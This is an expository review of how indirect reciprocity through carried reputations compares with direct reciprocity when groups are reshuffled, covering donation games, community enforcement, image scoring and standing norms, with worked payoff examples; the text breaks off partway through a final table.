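# Indirect reciprocity when groups are reshuffled: carried reputations compared with direct reciprocity

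## Reciprocity, reputation and what reshuffling changes

Reciprocity is one of the main explanations that biologists and economists give for cooperation between unrelated individuals. People help others at a cost to themselves because they tend to receive help in return. Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to what that partner did to oneself, while indirect reciprocity depends on what the partner did to others, usually summarized as a reputation. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, takes the distinction from the biologist Richard Alexander, who called reciprocity direct when the return on a good deed comes from the person who received the help and indirect when it comes from somebody else.

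The difference between direct and indirect reciprocity matters most where people keep changing partners. Someone who buys once from an online seller will probably never get the chance to repay good or bad service in kind, but the seller's next customer can read their review. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* argues that a concern for reputation can therefore make people cooperate even with those they are unlikely to meet again. Whether it does depends on the details of the game, what the new partners know, and how often they are mistaken.

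### The games

Most of the theory uses the donation game, in which one player, the donor, chooses whether to give another player, the recipient, a benefit b at a cost c to the donor, where b is larger than c. Giving counts as cooperating and refusing as defecting. If the donor defects, both players receive a payoff of zero.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes this game as the canonical benchmark of the field and says it removes direct reciprocity, leaving only the onlookers' judgement of the donor. This slightly overstates what the game does, since nothing in the payoffs stops the same two players from meeting again with the roles reversed. Models rule out direct reciprocity by how they match players, usually by drawing them from an infinite population so that no pair ever meets twice. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*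 (2012) does this, for example.

If two players are each both donor and recipient, and choose at the same time, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the row player's payoff, with the values for b = 3 and c = 1 in brackets.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c (2) | −c (−1) |
| **Defect** | b (3) | 0 (0) |

Defecting saves a player c, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets nothing, whereas each would have got b − c if both had cooperated.

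The version for groups keeps this structure. In the n-person game that Suzuki and Akiyama, in *Evolutionary phenomena of indirect reciprocity in n-person games*, use, a cooperator pays c once and the benefit b goes in equal parts to the n − 1 co-players. In a group of four, each of the other three gets b/3. If k of a player's co-players cooperate, then

- a cooperator earns kb/(n−1) − c
- a defector earns kb/(n−1).

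With n = 2, this reduces to the table above. Defection still saves exactly c, and each member of a fully cooperative group still earns b − c, whatever the group's size. But a player in a group can't refuse to help one bad co-player without also refusing all the others, which causes much of the difficulty with reciprocity in groups.

Some models use a public goods game instead. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each contribution of 1 is multiplied by R, and the n players share the total equally, contributors included. A contributor gets R/n back, so the net cost of cooperating is 1 − R/n. With three players and R = 2, cooperating costs 1/3 and gives the other two players 4/3 in total. This corresponds to a donation game in which b is four times c, so results from the two kinds of model can be compared.

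### When direct reciprocity works

Suppose two players stay together and, after each round, play another with probability w, the continuation probability. The average game then lasts 1/(1−w) rounds, or ten rounds if w is 0.9. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. An ALLD player always defects, and an ALLC player always cooperates.

Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, works out when tit-for-tat can hold its own against ALLD. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and earn b − c each time, which comes to (b−c)/(1−w) on average. An ALLD player who meets a tit-for-tat player collects b in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the partner has stopped cooperating. Among tit-for-tat players, then, defection brings no advantage if

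(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, and hence

w ≥ c/b.

For tit-for-tat to withstand ALLD, the strategy of always defecting, the chance of another round must be at least the ratio of cost to benefit. If the benefit of help is three times its cost, a chance of one in three is enough. Nowak argues that if tit-for-tat cannot withstand ALLD, no cooperative strategy can, so he regards the condition as necessary for any cooperative strategy in the repeated game.

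An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that, once common, earns more than any rare alternative. Tit-for-tat meets this condition against ALLD when w is strictly larger than c/b. (At equality, defectors do as well as tit-for-tat players against tit-for-tat and better against other defectors, so they can spread.) It does not meet the condition against ALLC, because if nobody makes mistakes, ALLC players among tit-for-tat players behave the same way and earn the same amount. ALLC can therefore become common, and defectors can then exploit it. Whether a strategy is stable thus depends on which rivals the model includes. Nowak notes that evolution often cycles between ALLD, tit-for-tat and ALLC because tit-for-tat does not keep ALLC out.

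ALLD is always stable in this game, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c in the first round with each of them and gets nothing back. So two outcomes are possible, depending on the starting mixture.

Modellers follow such a mixture over time using replicator dynamics, under which strategies grow in proportion to their payoff advantage. In Suzuki and Akiyama's version, a strategy's share in the next generation is its present share times its payoff divided by the population average. A strategy that makes up 10% of the population and earns 1.2 times the average will make up 12% one generation later. The generations may be biological, or they may represent people copying whoever does well.

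With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a tit-for-tat player earns 20 against another tit-for-tat player and −1 against a defector, while a defector earns 3 against a tit-for-tat player and 0 against another defector. If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, they do better than defectors when 20x − (1−x) > 3x, or x > 1/18. Under direct reciprocity, a minority of about 6% is therefore enough to take over, as long as partners stay together.

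### Six players, regrouped

Regrouping means dissolving all pairs or groups after a round and drawing new ones at random from the population. This changes the meaning of w, because another round may well follow, but it is worth something to a tit-for-tat player only if the same partner is in it.

Six players are split into two groups of three, with A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. Everyone cooperates except F. With b = 3 and c = 1, A, B and C earn 2 each. D and E, who get help only from each other, earn 0.5 each, and F earns 3. Suppose regrouping then puts F with A and B.

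If the players are anonymous, A and B cannot tell F from anyone else, so they can only cooperate with everybody or with nobody. If they cooperate, F can defect again and collect another 3.

If each player remembers only their own experience, memory doesn't help A and B, because neither has ever played with F. D and E know what F did, but they are now in the other group. Such a draw is not unusual. Of the ten possible pairs of new co-players for F, three include nobody who has met F before, six include one player who has, and one includes both D and E.

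A carried reputation stays with a player through regrouping and is visible to the new partners. With carried reputations, A and B can see that F defected in the last round and refuse to cooperate. A discriminator is a player who cooperates only with partners who have good reputations. In groups, a strict discriminator cooperates only if every co-player has a good reputation. If A and B are strict discriminators, F earns nothing in the second round.

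The next table shows how F fares over all ten draws. F defects in both rounds, and everyone else cooperates unless they know of F's defection. For comparison, a player who cooperated in both rounds among five cooperators would earn 4.

| What the new co-players know | F's average payoff in round 2 | F's total over two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (anonymous) | 3 | 6 |
| Own experience, 6 players | 1.8 | 4.8 |
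| Own experience, 1,000 players | 2.99 | 5.99 |
| Carried reputation, any number of players | 0 | 3 |

F does worse than a cooperator only in the last row. Six people who remember their own dealings reduce the gain from defecting, but at these values of b and c, two rounds are too few for this to make F do worse than a cooperator.

However, carrying reputations over also hurts A and B, who did nothing wrong. They earn nothing in the second round because withholding help from F means withholding it from each other. If both had cooperated despite F, each would have earned 0.5. Both also now have a refusal on their record. Under image scoring, which counts every cooperation as good and every defection as bad, that refusal gives them a bad reputation. Under standing, refusing to help a partner with a bad reputation is justified and doesn't harm the refuser's reputation.

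### What population size does

The third row of the table follows from a count. A player's next group has n − 1 other places, and each of the N − 1 other people in the population is equally likely to fill one of them. So a given former co-player is in the next group with probability (n−1)/(N−1), which is 2 in 5 for the six players and about 0.2% when N is 1,000.

Former partners might meet again later than the next round. Schmid, Chatterjee, Hilbe and Nowak (2021), who study a population from which pairs are repeatedly drawn at random, find that direct reciprocity can sustain full cooperation when the probability that two partners ever meet again is at least c/b. The earlier condition has the same form but uses the probability of a next round. If the whole population plays in pairs and regroups after every round, the probability of meeting again is w/((1−w)(N−1) + w). For w = 0.9 it is 64%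 among six players and 0.9% among 1,000, so help has to be worth about 1.6 times its cost in the small population and 112 times its cost in the large one.

Very long games can make up for this. With 1,000 players and help worth three times its cost, direct reciprocity becomes possible again once the average game lasts about 500 rounds, but each player would then have to keep track of some 400 different partners. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* cites this kind of memory burden, and the risk of misreading what a partner did, as reasons why direct reciprocity becomes hard to practise in medium-sized or large populations and leaves room for reputation.

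A carried reputation remains useful after reshuffling because new partners need not have met its bearer. In Nowak's simplest model of reputation, the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, q, replaces w in the condition for direct reciprocity. Population size is not part of the condition, but it may matter indirectly in real communities, where it is surely harder to stay informed about a thousand people than about six. Sigmund thinks that direct observation is unlikely to keep people well enough informed, and that they depend on gossip and therefore on language.

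### A carried reputation is already a mixture

In a small population, direct and indirect reciprocity overlap even when players use only reputations. Suppose the regrouping had put F back with D. D sees F's bad reputation and refuses. Since F earned that reputation by defecting on D and E, D's refusal is direct reciprocity. A would also have refused in D's place, but that refusal would be indirect reciprocity. Both players apply the same rule to the same information, so an outside observer who sees only the refusals cannot tell them apart. Among the six players, the chance that any given co-player's last act before regrouping was partly towards the player now judging them is 2 in 5.

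Schmid and colleagues note that players using "indirect" reciprocity in their model consider all of a partner's actions, including those they experienced themselves. When the same two people meet twice in a row, the second meeting therefore depends on the first, though this hardly ever happens in large populations. They also tested a version in which players could ignore their own experience altogether, and got similar results.

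Suzuki and Akiyama also assume an infinite population, which removes the overlap completely. This assumption is convenient for a proof, but laboratory groups are small. If twelve people play in random pairs, each has a 1 in 11 chance of drawing their last partner again. Sigmund goes further and calls models that isolate indirect reciprocity from direct reciprocity and from group interactions "artificial devices", useful for thought experiments but far from reality.

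Combining direct and indirect evidence in a single mark also hides conflicts between them. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who has had good experiences with Bob but notices that he defects on others. She would cooperate with him under direct reciprocity but refuse under indirect reciprocity. Alice faces this conflict only if she also has her own memory of Bob, because a single good-or-bad mark has already merged both kinds of evidence.

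### Two kinds of error

An implementation error occurs when a player who intends to cooperate fails to do so. An assessment error occurs when an observer misreads an action and gives the actor the wrong reputation. Models usually include each error with a small fixed probability.

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the partner copies the defection in the next round, the first player copies it back in the round after, and the two take turns defecting until another accident happens. Their average payoff falls by half. This damage stays between the two players, but a bad reputation acquired by accident follows a player into every new group, where others can withhold cooperation from innocent co-players too.

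Wei and colleagues find that the effect of an assessment error depends on its direction. In their model, wrongly giving someone a bad reputation has almost the same effect on the stability of cooperation as an accidental defection, because the accident does most of its harm through the bad reputation that follows. Wrongly giving someone a good reputation makes good reputations more common but defectors harder to spot.

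The effect of an assessment error also depends on whether observers share it. With public reputations, everyone holds the same opinion of a player, so an error misleads the whole population. With private reputations, each observer holds their own opinion, and one error is enough to make two observers disagree. If one of them then refuses to help a player whom the other considers good, the refusal seems justified to the observer who refused but unprovoked to the other.

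## Cooperation among changing partners before image scoring, 1979 to 1997

Economists worked on cooperation between changing partners well before biologists built models of image scoring. Kawakami (2018) credits Robert Rosenthal with devising the usual framework in 1979, in which players repeat the same game but draw a new opponent at random each time. The victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so somebody else has to punish the defector, which economists call community enforcement. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that this can work even if players know only what has happened to them, and that it works much better if they carry labels.

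### Contagious punishment

Pei (2023), in the teaching notes *Lecture 16*, describes Kandori's contagion strategy for an even number of anonymous players who are paired at random each round to play the prisoner's dilemma. A player cooperates until one of their games ends in anything other than mutual cooperation, and then defects against everyone for good. Each victim defects against new partners, who then do the same, until the whole population defects and the original defector has nobody left to exploit.

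The number of defectors can at most double each round. Among six players, one defection usually ends all cooperation within three or four rounds. Among 1,000, defection takes nine or ten rounds to reach half the population, and in the first seven rounds the original defector has about a one in nine chance of meeting anyone who retaliates. Defection therefore spreads slowly in a large population, although doubling the population adds only about one round to the time it takes.

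Even so, the contagion strategy deters defection in much shorter games than tit-for-tat does. With b = 3 and c = 1, an average game of about nine rounds is enough to deter a lone defector among 1,000 players who all follow the contagion strategy, whereas tit-for-tat needs about 500 rounds. Shorter games are enough because the defector can be punished by anyone the defection has reached, not only by the original victim.

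It is less clear that victims would want to pass the defection on. A player who meets a defector in the first round knows that hardly anyone else is defecting yet. Cooperating with the next partner would slow the spread, and a player who expects many more rounds may prefer that to saving c. Kandori's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that players lose much more by cooperating with a defector than they gain by defecting on a cooperator. Pei notes that this loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows. The assumption cannot hold in the donation game, where a player loses c by cooperating with a defector and gains the same c by defecting on a cooperator.

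Glenn Ellison's 1994 solution makes the punishment milder. After each round, a random signal that everyone can see may trigger an amnesty, and all players cooperate again. Amnesties have to be rare enough that players still don't gain by starting to defect, but frequent enough that players who meet a defector are willing to defect in turn. Ellison proved that such a frequency always exists if players are patient enough, because one more defector makes less difference the more there already are. In the example with 1,000 players, if w is 0.99, a 10% chance of an amnesty after each round would work.

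Ellison also found that players can do without the signal by treating, say, every eleventh round as a separate game, so that a defection spreads only within that game. Jindani (*Community enforcement using modal actions*, 2019) quotes his remark that one might then see players "cheating on every third Friday but cooperating on all other days".

Under Kandori's original strategy, a single accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. If 1,000 players each defect by accident once in 1,000 moves on average, only 37% of rounds pass without an accident. Amnesties let a population recover from accidents, but not from a player who never cooperates. Ahn and Suominen (1999) point out in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement* that one such "insane" player can destroy cooperation for everybody.

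Contagion also works only if defection is profitable in itself. A buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by refusing to buy from the next, who is probably honest. Pei concludes that contagion strategies cannot sustain honest trade in such a game.

### Labels and statuses

Labels let strangers know whom to punish. Kandori's examples are a reputation, a membership and a licence. Jindani explains that a player's label in Kandori's model is the number of rounds for which partners should punish them. A player who defects without cause gets a positive number, and partners refuse to cooperate with that player until it reaches zero. Partners who fail to punish also get a positive number, which gives them a reason to do so.

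In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, one round of punishment is enough if w is at least 1/3, since the defector saves 1 now and loses 3 in the next round if there is one. This threshold is the same as for tit-for-tat between permanent partners and does not depend on population size. Here, punishing someone by refusing to help saves the punisher c. In other games, punishing can lower the punisher's payoff, and Kandori has to assume that the players can reward those who punish.

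Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite, in a paper of 1995, used the word "statuses" for much the same thing. Ahn and Suominen summarize the rules that the two models share:

- each player carries a label
- two players who meet see each other's labels before they act
- their labels and actions in this round determine their labels in the next.

Economists call this local information processing because players don't need to know how labels are distributed across the rest of the population. Hasker notes that Kandori extended the results to finite populations with random matching, but that Kandori's strategy fails if even one player can choose whom to meet. The strategy therefore depends on random regrouping, which makes direct reciprocity harder.

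Fudenberg and Wolitzky observe in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that both models leave out noise. Kandori's labels still allow cooperation to recover after a mistaken defection, because each punishment has a fixed length, and Jindani counts them as robust in this sense. However, Dal Bó (2005) shows in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* that norms that sustain themselves in this way can support inequality and discrimination as well as cooperation.

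Kandori did not explain how the information would reach the players, which he thought might be the most important question his paper left open. Ahn and Suominen mention medieval judges and credit bureaus as possible record-keepers, but their model relies on gossip among buyers. In each round, every buyer watches N other trades and hears from N other buyers before dealing with a seller. Each of these informants has also watched N trades per round, so the number of available reports grows with N squared. The N needed to keep sellers honest therefore grows only with the square root of the population, so a market 100 times as large needs about ten times as many contacts per buyer. If contacts are costly and the market is large, some sellers must sometimes cheat, because otherwise buyers would have no reason to pay for information.

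### Good standing

Robert Sugden had already described a simpler system of this kind in 1986. In his system, each player has either good or bad standing, and everyone starts with good standing. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, gives the rules for two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma:

| Own standing | Partner's standing | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
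| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Good | **Good** |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |

Players lose their good standing by defecting without justification, and regain it by cooperating. A defection is justified only if the player is in good standing and the partner is not.

A strategy called contrite tit-for-tat follows these rules and cooperates unless the player is in good standing and the partner is in bad standing. Suppose A defects on B by accident, with b = 3 and c = 1. A earns 3 and B loses 1. In the next round B defects, while A accepts the punishment and cooperates, so B earns 3 and A loses 1. Both are now in good standing and cooperate again. Each has earned 2 less than they would have without the accident, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have kept taking turns defecting.

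Contrite tit-for-tat works less well when players misread each other's moves. If A wrongly believes that B has defected, A refuses to help B and considers this justified. B sees an unprovoked refusal and refuses in turn. Sigmund notes that both players then keep punishing each other in good faith.

Sugden also applied standing to groups. In each round, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can provide some. Members keep their good standing as long as they help everyone in need who is in good standing, and they may refuse the rest. With five members, b = 3 and c = 1, a person in need receives 12 if everybody helps. If the next act of help restores a member's standing, as in the table, and w = 0.9, someone who refuses once saves 1 but loses about 2.6 on average, because they may need help before making amends. Sugden argued that such a strategy could support a form of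 mutual insurance.

Unlike in the n-person donation game, help here goes to one identifiable person, so refusing a bad member harms nobody else.

Avner Greif (1989) describes a similar rule among a group of eleventh-century Mediterranean traders. The traders employed other members of their coalition as overseas agents, who had opportunities to cheat them. They agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated any member. If the cheat later traded as a merchant, agents who cheated him would not count as cheats. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, use Greif's account as a historical example of a reputation system.

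Someone who cheats a cheat is judged the same way under the traders' rule as under standing. But the traders' rule is harsher, because a dishonest agent could never work for the coalition again, whereas Sugden's players can regain their standing. Permanent exclusion strengthens the deterrent, but it would also make a false accusation very harmful.

### Loops of help and larger groups

Biologists came to the subject by studying altruism. Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that people who had received help might then help a third party. Alexander went further in his 1987 book, claiming that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity.

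Sigmund describes two mechanisms from Alexander's book. In the first, a loop, A helps B, B helps C and C helps A. In the second, C watches A help B and later helps A, and then A helps C. The loop needs no observers, whereas the second mechanism relies on C learning about A from an interaction C took no part in.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied loops in 1989 and found that loops were unlikely to sustain cooperation unless they were small, closed and long-lasting. To see why, suppose each of n members helps the next only if they received help in the previous round. If A stops helping, the refusals take n − 1 rounds to reach A, who still receives b in each of those rounds. A therefore gains nothing by defecting only if wⁿ⁻¹ ≥ c/b. For n = 2, this is the usual condition for tit-for-tat.

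Boyd and Richerson had raised a related doubt about groups in 1988. According to Takezawa's summary in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, they concluded that reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in the repeated n-person prisoner's dilemma. Extending the example from the previous section (b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9) shows the problem. If reciprocators cooperate in the first round, and afterwards only when all their co-players cooperated in the round before, one defector is enough to end cooperation from the second round on.

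If x is the share of reciprocators in the population, all n − 1 co-players are reciprocators with probability xⁿ⁻¹, and a reciprocator in such a group earns 18 more than a defector would over the rounds after the first. In every group, a reciprocator earns 1 less than a defector would in the first round. Reciprocators therefore do better only if xⁿ⁻¹ is larger than 1/18. The table shows what this condition requires for different group sizes, along with the continuation probability that a loop of the same size needs.

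| Members | Share of reciprocators needed in groups | Continuation probability needed in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.94 |

In pairs, a small minority of reciprocators can take over a population of defectors, but in groups of ten they can spread only if they are already a large majority. Reciprocators could tolerate one or two defectors, but a lone defector in an otherwise cooperative group would then go unpunished.

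Takezawa thinks Boyd and Richerson's pessimistic conclusion was premature. In his model, members continuously adjust how much they cooperate based on the average contribution of the others, and this one change alters the results significantly. The conclusion may therefore apply mainly to reciprocators who either cooperate fully or stop altogether.

Reciprocity in both loops and groups requires the members to stay together. Regrouping breaks up a loop before help can return to the member who gave it, and in groups it removes the later rounds in which reciprocators gain their advantage.

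### Observer tit-for-tat

In 1992, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin turned Alexander's watching mechanism, which doesn't need a closed loop, into a strategy called observer tit-for-tat. Their players meet in pairs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and sometimes see a future partner's last interaction with somebody else. Observer tit-for-tat defects in the first round if the partner was seen defecting in that interaction, and otherwise cooperates. From the second round on, it is ordinary tit-for-tat. It was the first strategy to combine direct and indirect reciprocity, using reputation for strangers and experience for known partners.

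To see when the extra information helps, let q be the probability that a player has seen a new partner's last interaction. A rare defector among players of observer tit-for-tat gets b in the first round only if the partner has not seen them defect, and nothing afterwards. The defector therefore earns (1 − q)b on average, compared with (b − c)/(1 − w) for everyone else. Defecting brings no advantage if

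1 − (1 − q)(1 − w) ≥ c/b.

The left side is the probability that the partner has seen the defector's last action, or that there will be another round, or both. If q is zero, the condition becomes w ≥ c/b, as for tit-for-tat. With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat fails when w is 0.2, and observation alone would fail when q is 0.2. Observer tit-for-tat withstands defectors when w and q are both 0.2, because the left side is then 0.36, which is greater than c/b.

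Pollock and Dugatkin found that observer tit-for-tat can be stable against defectors when tit-for-tat is not, even if partners never meet again. Each pair then plays only one round, and observer tit-for-tat becomes the discriminator strategy. They also noted that observer tit-for-tat may need a smaller initial cluster than tit-for-tat to invade a population of defectors.

However, observer tit-for-tat does not always do better. Suppose A sees B defect on F but doesn't know that B was retaliating. When A and B meet, A defects and B cooperates, and the two then take turns defecting. If each has seen the other retaliate against somebody else, both start by defecting and never cooperate. Such misunderstandings are most likely where defectors are common, because reciprocators there have often retaliated. If partners usually stay together long enough for tit-for-tat to work anyway, the extra information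 may do more harm than good. Under Sugden's standing rule, B's retaliation would not count against B, but A would need to know F's standing as well as what B did.

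## Image scoring, its failure and the norms that replaced it, 1998 to 2006

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled cooperation between partners who practically never meet again, a case in which observer tit-for-tat reduces to the discriminator strategy. They accepted that direct and indirect reciprocity occur together in real communities, but left direct reciprocity out of their models to study the effect of reputation alone.

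### Scores in a simulated population

In the image-scoring simulations, 100 players begin each generation with an image score of zero. The program repeatedly draws a donor and a recipient at random. Donors gain a point if they help and lose one if they refuse, whoever the recipient is. Each player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. A player with k = 0 therefore helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Players with k = −5 always help (ALLC), and those with k = 6 never do (ALLD).

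With 125 pairs per generation, each player has 2.5 interactions on average, and only about 3% of players meet the same person twice. The recipient of help gains ten times what the helper gives up. In the run that Nowak and Sigmund describe, k = 0 replaced a random mixture of strategies within 166 generations.

About two interactions per lifetime can be enough for cooperation. A defector with two interactions loses out only if they are first a donor and then a recipient, which happens one time in four. This small risk still deters defection because a recipient gains so much more from help than the donor gives up.

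Cooperation did not last when Nowak and Sigmund added rare mutations. As happens with tit-for-tat, near-unconditional cooperators (k = −4 or −5) spread by chance and defectors then exploited them, until strict discriminators displaced the defectors and the cycle started again. Cooperation lasted much longer in runs without unconditional cooperators.

Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations in which only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each interaction and updated the donor's score. Cooperative strategies then made up 90% of the population on average with 20 players, 47% with 50 and 18% with 100. They attribute this decline to the smaller fraction of players who see each act in a larger population. However, players had 20 interactions per generation in these runs, so any two players in the population of 20 met about once per generation on average. Many of the meetings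 in that population must have been repeats, and since recipients also remember what donors did to them, some of the cooperation may have come from direct reciprocity.

### Good, bad and the value of being known

For the mathematical analysis, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two values. Players are good if they helped the last time they were donors, and bad if they refused. A discriminator knows a recipient's reputation with probability q and treats unknown recipients as good.

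This trust in strangers follows from Nowak and Sigmund's model. If discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, those who trust strangers more readily do better, because helping in the first round gives them a good reputation for the next.

Suppose everyone is a discriminator and the game is long. A defector saves c each time they are a donor, but loses b each time they meet a donor who knows their reputation. Defection therefore does not pay if bq is larger than c, or

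q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the reputations of more than a third of the people they meet. This is a minimum, because a game can end before a player with a bad reputation has missed out on much help. If each player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient in every round, the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), where q is the fraction of reputations that donors know. The average must therefore exceed two rounds if donors know everyone's reputation, five if they know half and eleven if they know 40%.

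The condition resembles the one for direct reciprocity, and Nowak and Sigmund found other similarities between the two kinds of reciprocity. For example, ALLD and a small share of discriminators cannot coexist for long, since one takes over. But the equations for the two kinds differ in an important way, as the payoffs below show. The population is 60% reciprocators, 30% ALLC players and 10% defectors, with b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and no errors. Everyone is both a donor and a recipient in each round. The reciprocators are tit-for-tat players if partners stay together, and discriminators who know everyone's reputation if partners change.

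| Strategy | Total payoff, same partner throughout | Total payoff, new partners every round |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| ALLD | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Reciprocators | 17.9 | 15.8 |

ALLC and ALLD players earn the same whether reciprocity is direct or indirect. Under direct reciprocity, tit-for-tat players do better than ALLC players because they stop helping defectors, and their cooperative partners never learn of these refusals. Under image scoring, discriminators also save c by refusing to help a defector, but the refusal gives them a bad reputation, so other discriminators refuse to help them. ALLC players therefore do better than the discriminators who keep defectors in check.

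The exact length of the game matters too. If everyone knows that there are only two rounds, discriminators refuse defectors only in the second, when reputation no longer has any value. They then do slightly better than ALLC players whenever defectors are present. With b = 3 and c = 1, three things can happen when a few defectors enter a mixture of discriminators and ALLC players:

- If discriminators make up more than two thirds, the defectors die out at once.
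- If they make up between half and two thirds, the defectors spread for a while and then die out.
- If they make up less than half, the defectors take over.

A failed invasion by defectors in the middle range strengthens cooperation. If the population starts with 60% discriminators and 40% ALLC players, defectors peak at just under 4%, and discriminators make up 75% once the defectors are gone. Frequent invasions can therefore protect cooperation, since without them the share of discriminators may drift below one half. Nowak and Sigmund describe defection as a mutant that can succeed only if it is rare. The middle range disappears if the game has a constant continuation probability instead of a fixed length.

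### Why discriminators do worse than ALLC

Without errors, discriminators in a population with no defectors earn as much as ALLC players, because nobody has a reason to refuse help. Errors change this, so let s be the probability that an intended act of help succeeds, and a the probability of an assessment error in either direction.

Suppose everyone is a discriminator except for one player, who intends to help in a fraction y of their turns as a donor. This player actually helps in a fraction sy of them. Their chance of having a good reputation is therefore

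sy(1 − a) + (1 − sy)a = a + sy(1 − 2a).

The first term covers help that others read correctly, and the second covers refusals that others mistake for help. If the player is once a donor and once a recipient in each round, they receive bs times this probability and pay csy, so they earn

abs + s[bs(1 − 2a) − c] y.

This is a straight line in y. Its slope, s[bs(1 − 2a) − c], is what a player gains by always intending to help instead of never intending to. Helping everyone is best if the slope is positive, and helping nobody is best if it is negative. Discriminators help some people and refuse others, so they always fall between ALLC and ALLD. They can match the better of the two only if the slope is exactly zero, in which case all strategies earn the same.

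With b = 3, c = 1, a = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the slope is 0.9 × (2.16 − 1), or about 1.04. An ALLD player earns 0.27, only because some observers mistake refusals for help, while an ALLC player earns 1.31.

Let g be the share of discriminators with a good reputation. They intend to help only good recipients, so y equals g, and g = 0.1 + 0.72g. This gives g = 0.36 and a payoff of 0.64 for discriminators, less than half of what the ALLC player earns. Only about a third of the population has a good reputation, even though nobody intends to exploit a cooperator. Each accidental refusal gives someone a bad reputation, the next donor refuses to help that person and gets a bad reputation too, and so on.

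Making errors rarer does not solve the problem. If each kind of error happens 1% of the time, the share of good reputations still falls to 34% in the long run, although it takes about 23 rounds to get halfway there. ALLC players then earn 1.92 and discriminators 0.66. Rare errors do less damage in short games because refusals have less time to spread.

The same calculation shows why Nowak and Sigmund's condition cannot prevent this. If donors know a recipient's reputation with probability q, the slope becomes s[bqs(1 − 2a) − c]. Without errors, the slope is positive when q > c/b, so the same condition that keeps ALLD players out also makes unconditional helping the best response to a population of discriminators.

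In 2001, Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected that under image scoring, donors who care about their own payoff have no reason to look at the recipient's score, because only their own score affects the help they will receive. But if nobody looks at recipients' scores, a good score brings no benefit. Nowak and Sigmund had already simulated players who considered only their own score, and these players cooperated less than 0.1% of the time.

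### From ALLC to ALLD

ALLC players who enter a population of discriminators do not replace them completely. As they spread, fewer donors care about reputations, and the reward for a good one shrinks. If x is the share of discriminators, the slope becomes s[bsx(1 − 2a) − c], which reaches zero when

x = c / [bs(1 − 2a)].

In the example, this happens at 46% discriminators and 54% ALLC players. Everyone then earns about 1.58 per round, compared with the 0.64 that discriminators earned by themselves. But a defector who enters the population also earns 1.58, because too few donors still refuse to help people with bad reputations.

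From this point on, the number of defectors depends on chance. As long as defectors make up less than about 35% of the population, the mixture returns to about 46% discriminators after small disturbances. Above that level, a slight fall in the number of discriminators is enough for defectors to increase until they take over.

Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, describes the same path for a model in which intended help sometimes fails. Discriminators and ALLC players can sustain high cooperation for some time, but random shocks eventually lead to a population of defectors. He adds that the same happens to tit-for-tat under direct reciprocity, although the details differ.

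### How standing restores the incentive

In *A tale of two defectors* (2003), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd showed that indirect reciprocity cannot be based on image scoring once players make errors, but that it can be evolutionarily stable if players use a different norm, standing.

The simplest version of standing makes a donor bad for refusing a good recipient and good for everything else. To see how this changes the incentives, suppose again that everyone except one player is a discriminator, and that everyone shares the same opinion of each player, including any mistaken ones. The player now has two decisions to make:

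- Helping good recipients is worth s[bs(1 − 2a) − c] per good recipient, the same as under image scoring.
- Helping bad recipients costs cs per bad recipient and brings nothing, because refusing them is just as good for the player's reputation.

If bs(1 − 2a) is larger than c, the best strategy is therefore to help good recipients and refuse bad ones, as discriminators do. With s = 0.9 and a = 0.1, help must be worth more than about 1.4 times its cost. Above that level, players have a reason to help everybody under image scoring, but to discriminate under standing.

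Standing also stops one accident from causing a chain of refusals. With the same error rates as before, 83% of discriminators have a good reputation, compared with 36% under image scoring.

*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes the norm of that name, which also gives donors a bad reputation for helping a bad recipient. The norm emerged from natural selection and mutation in a model where selection acts on groups as well as individuals. Under shunning, donors become good only by helping a good recipient, and meeting a bad recipient makes them bad whatever they do. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* lists simple standing, stern judging and shunning as the three norms of this type under which discriminators are stable.

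The next table gives the payoff per round for a discriminator, a rare ALLC player and a rare ALLD player in a population of discriminators, with b = 3, c = 1, a = 0.1 and s = 0.9.

| Norm | Discriminator | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0.64 | 1.31 | 0.27 |
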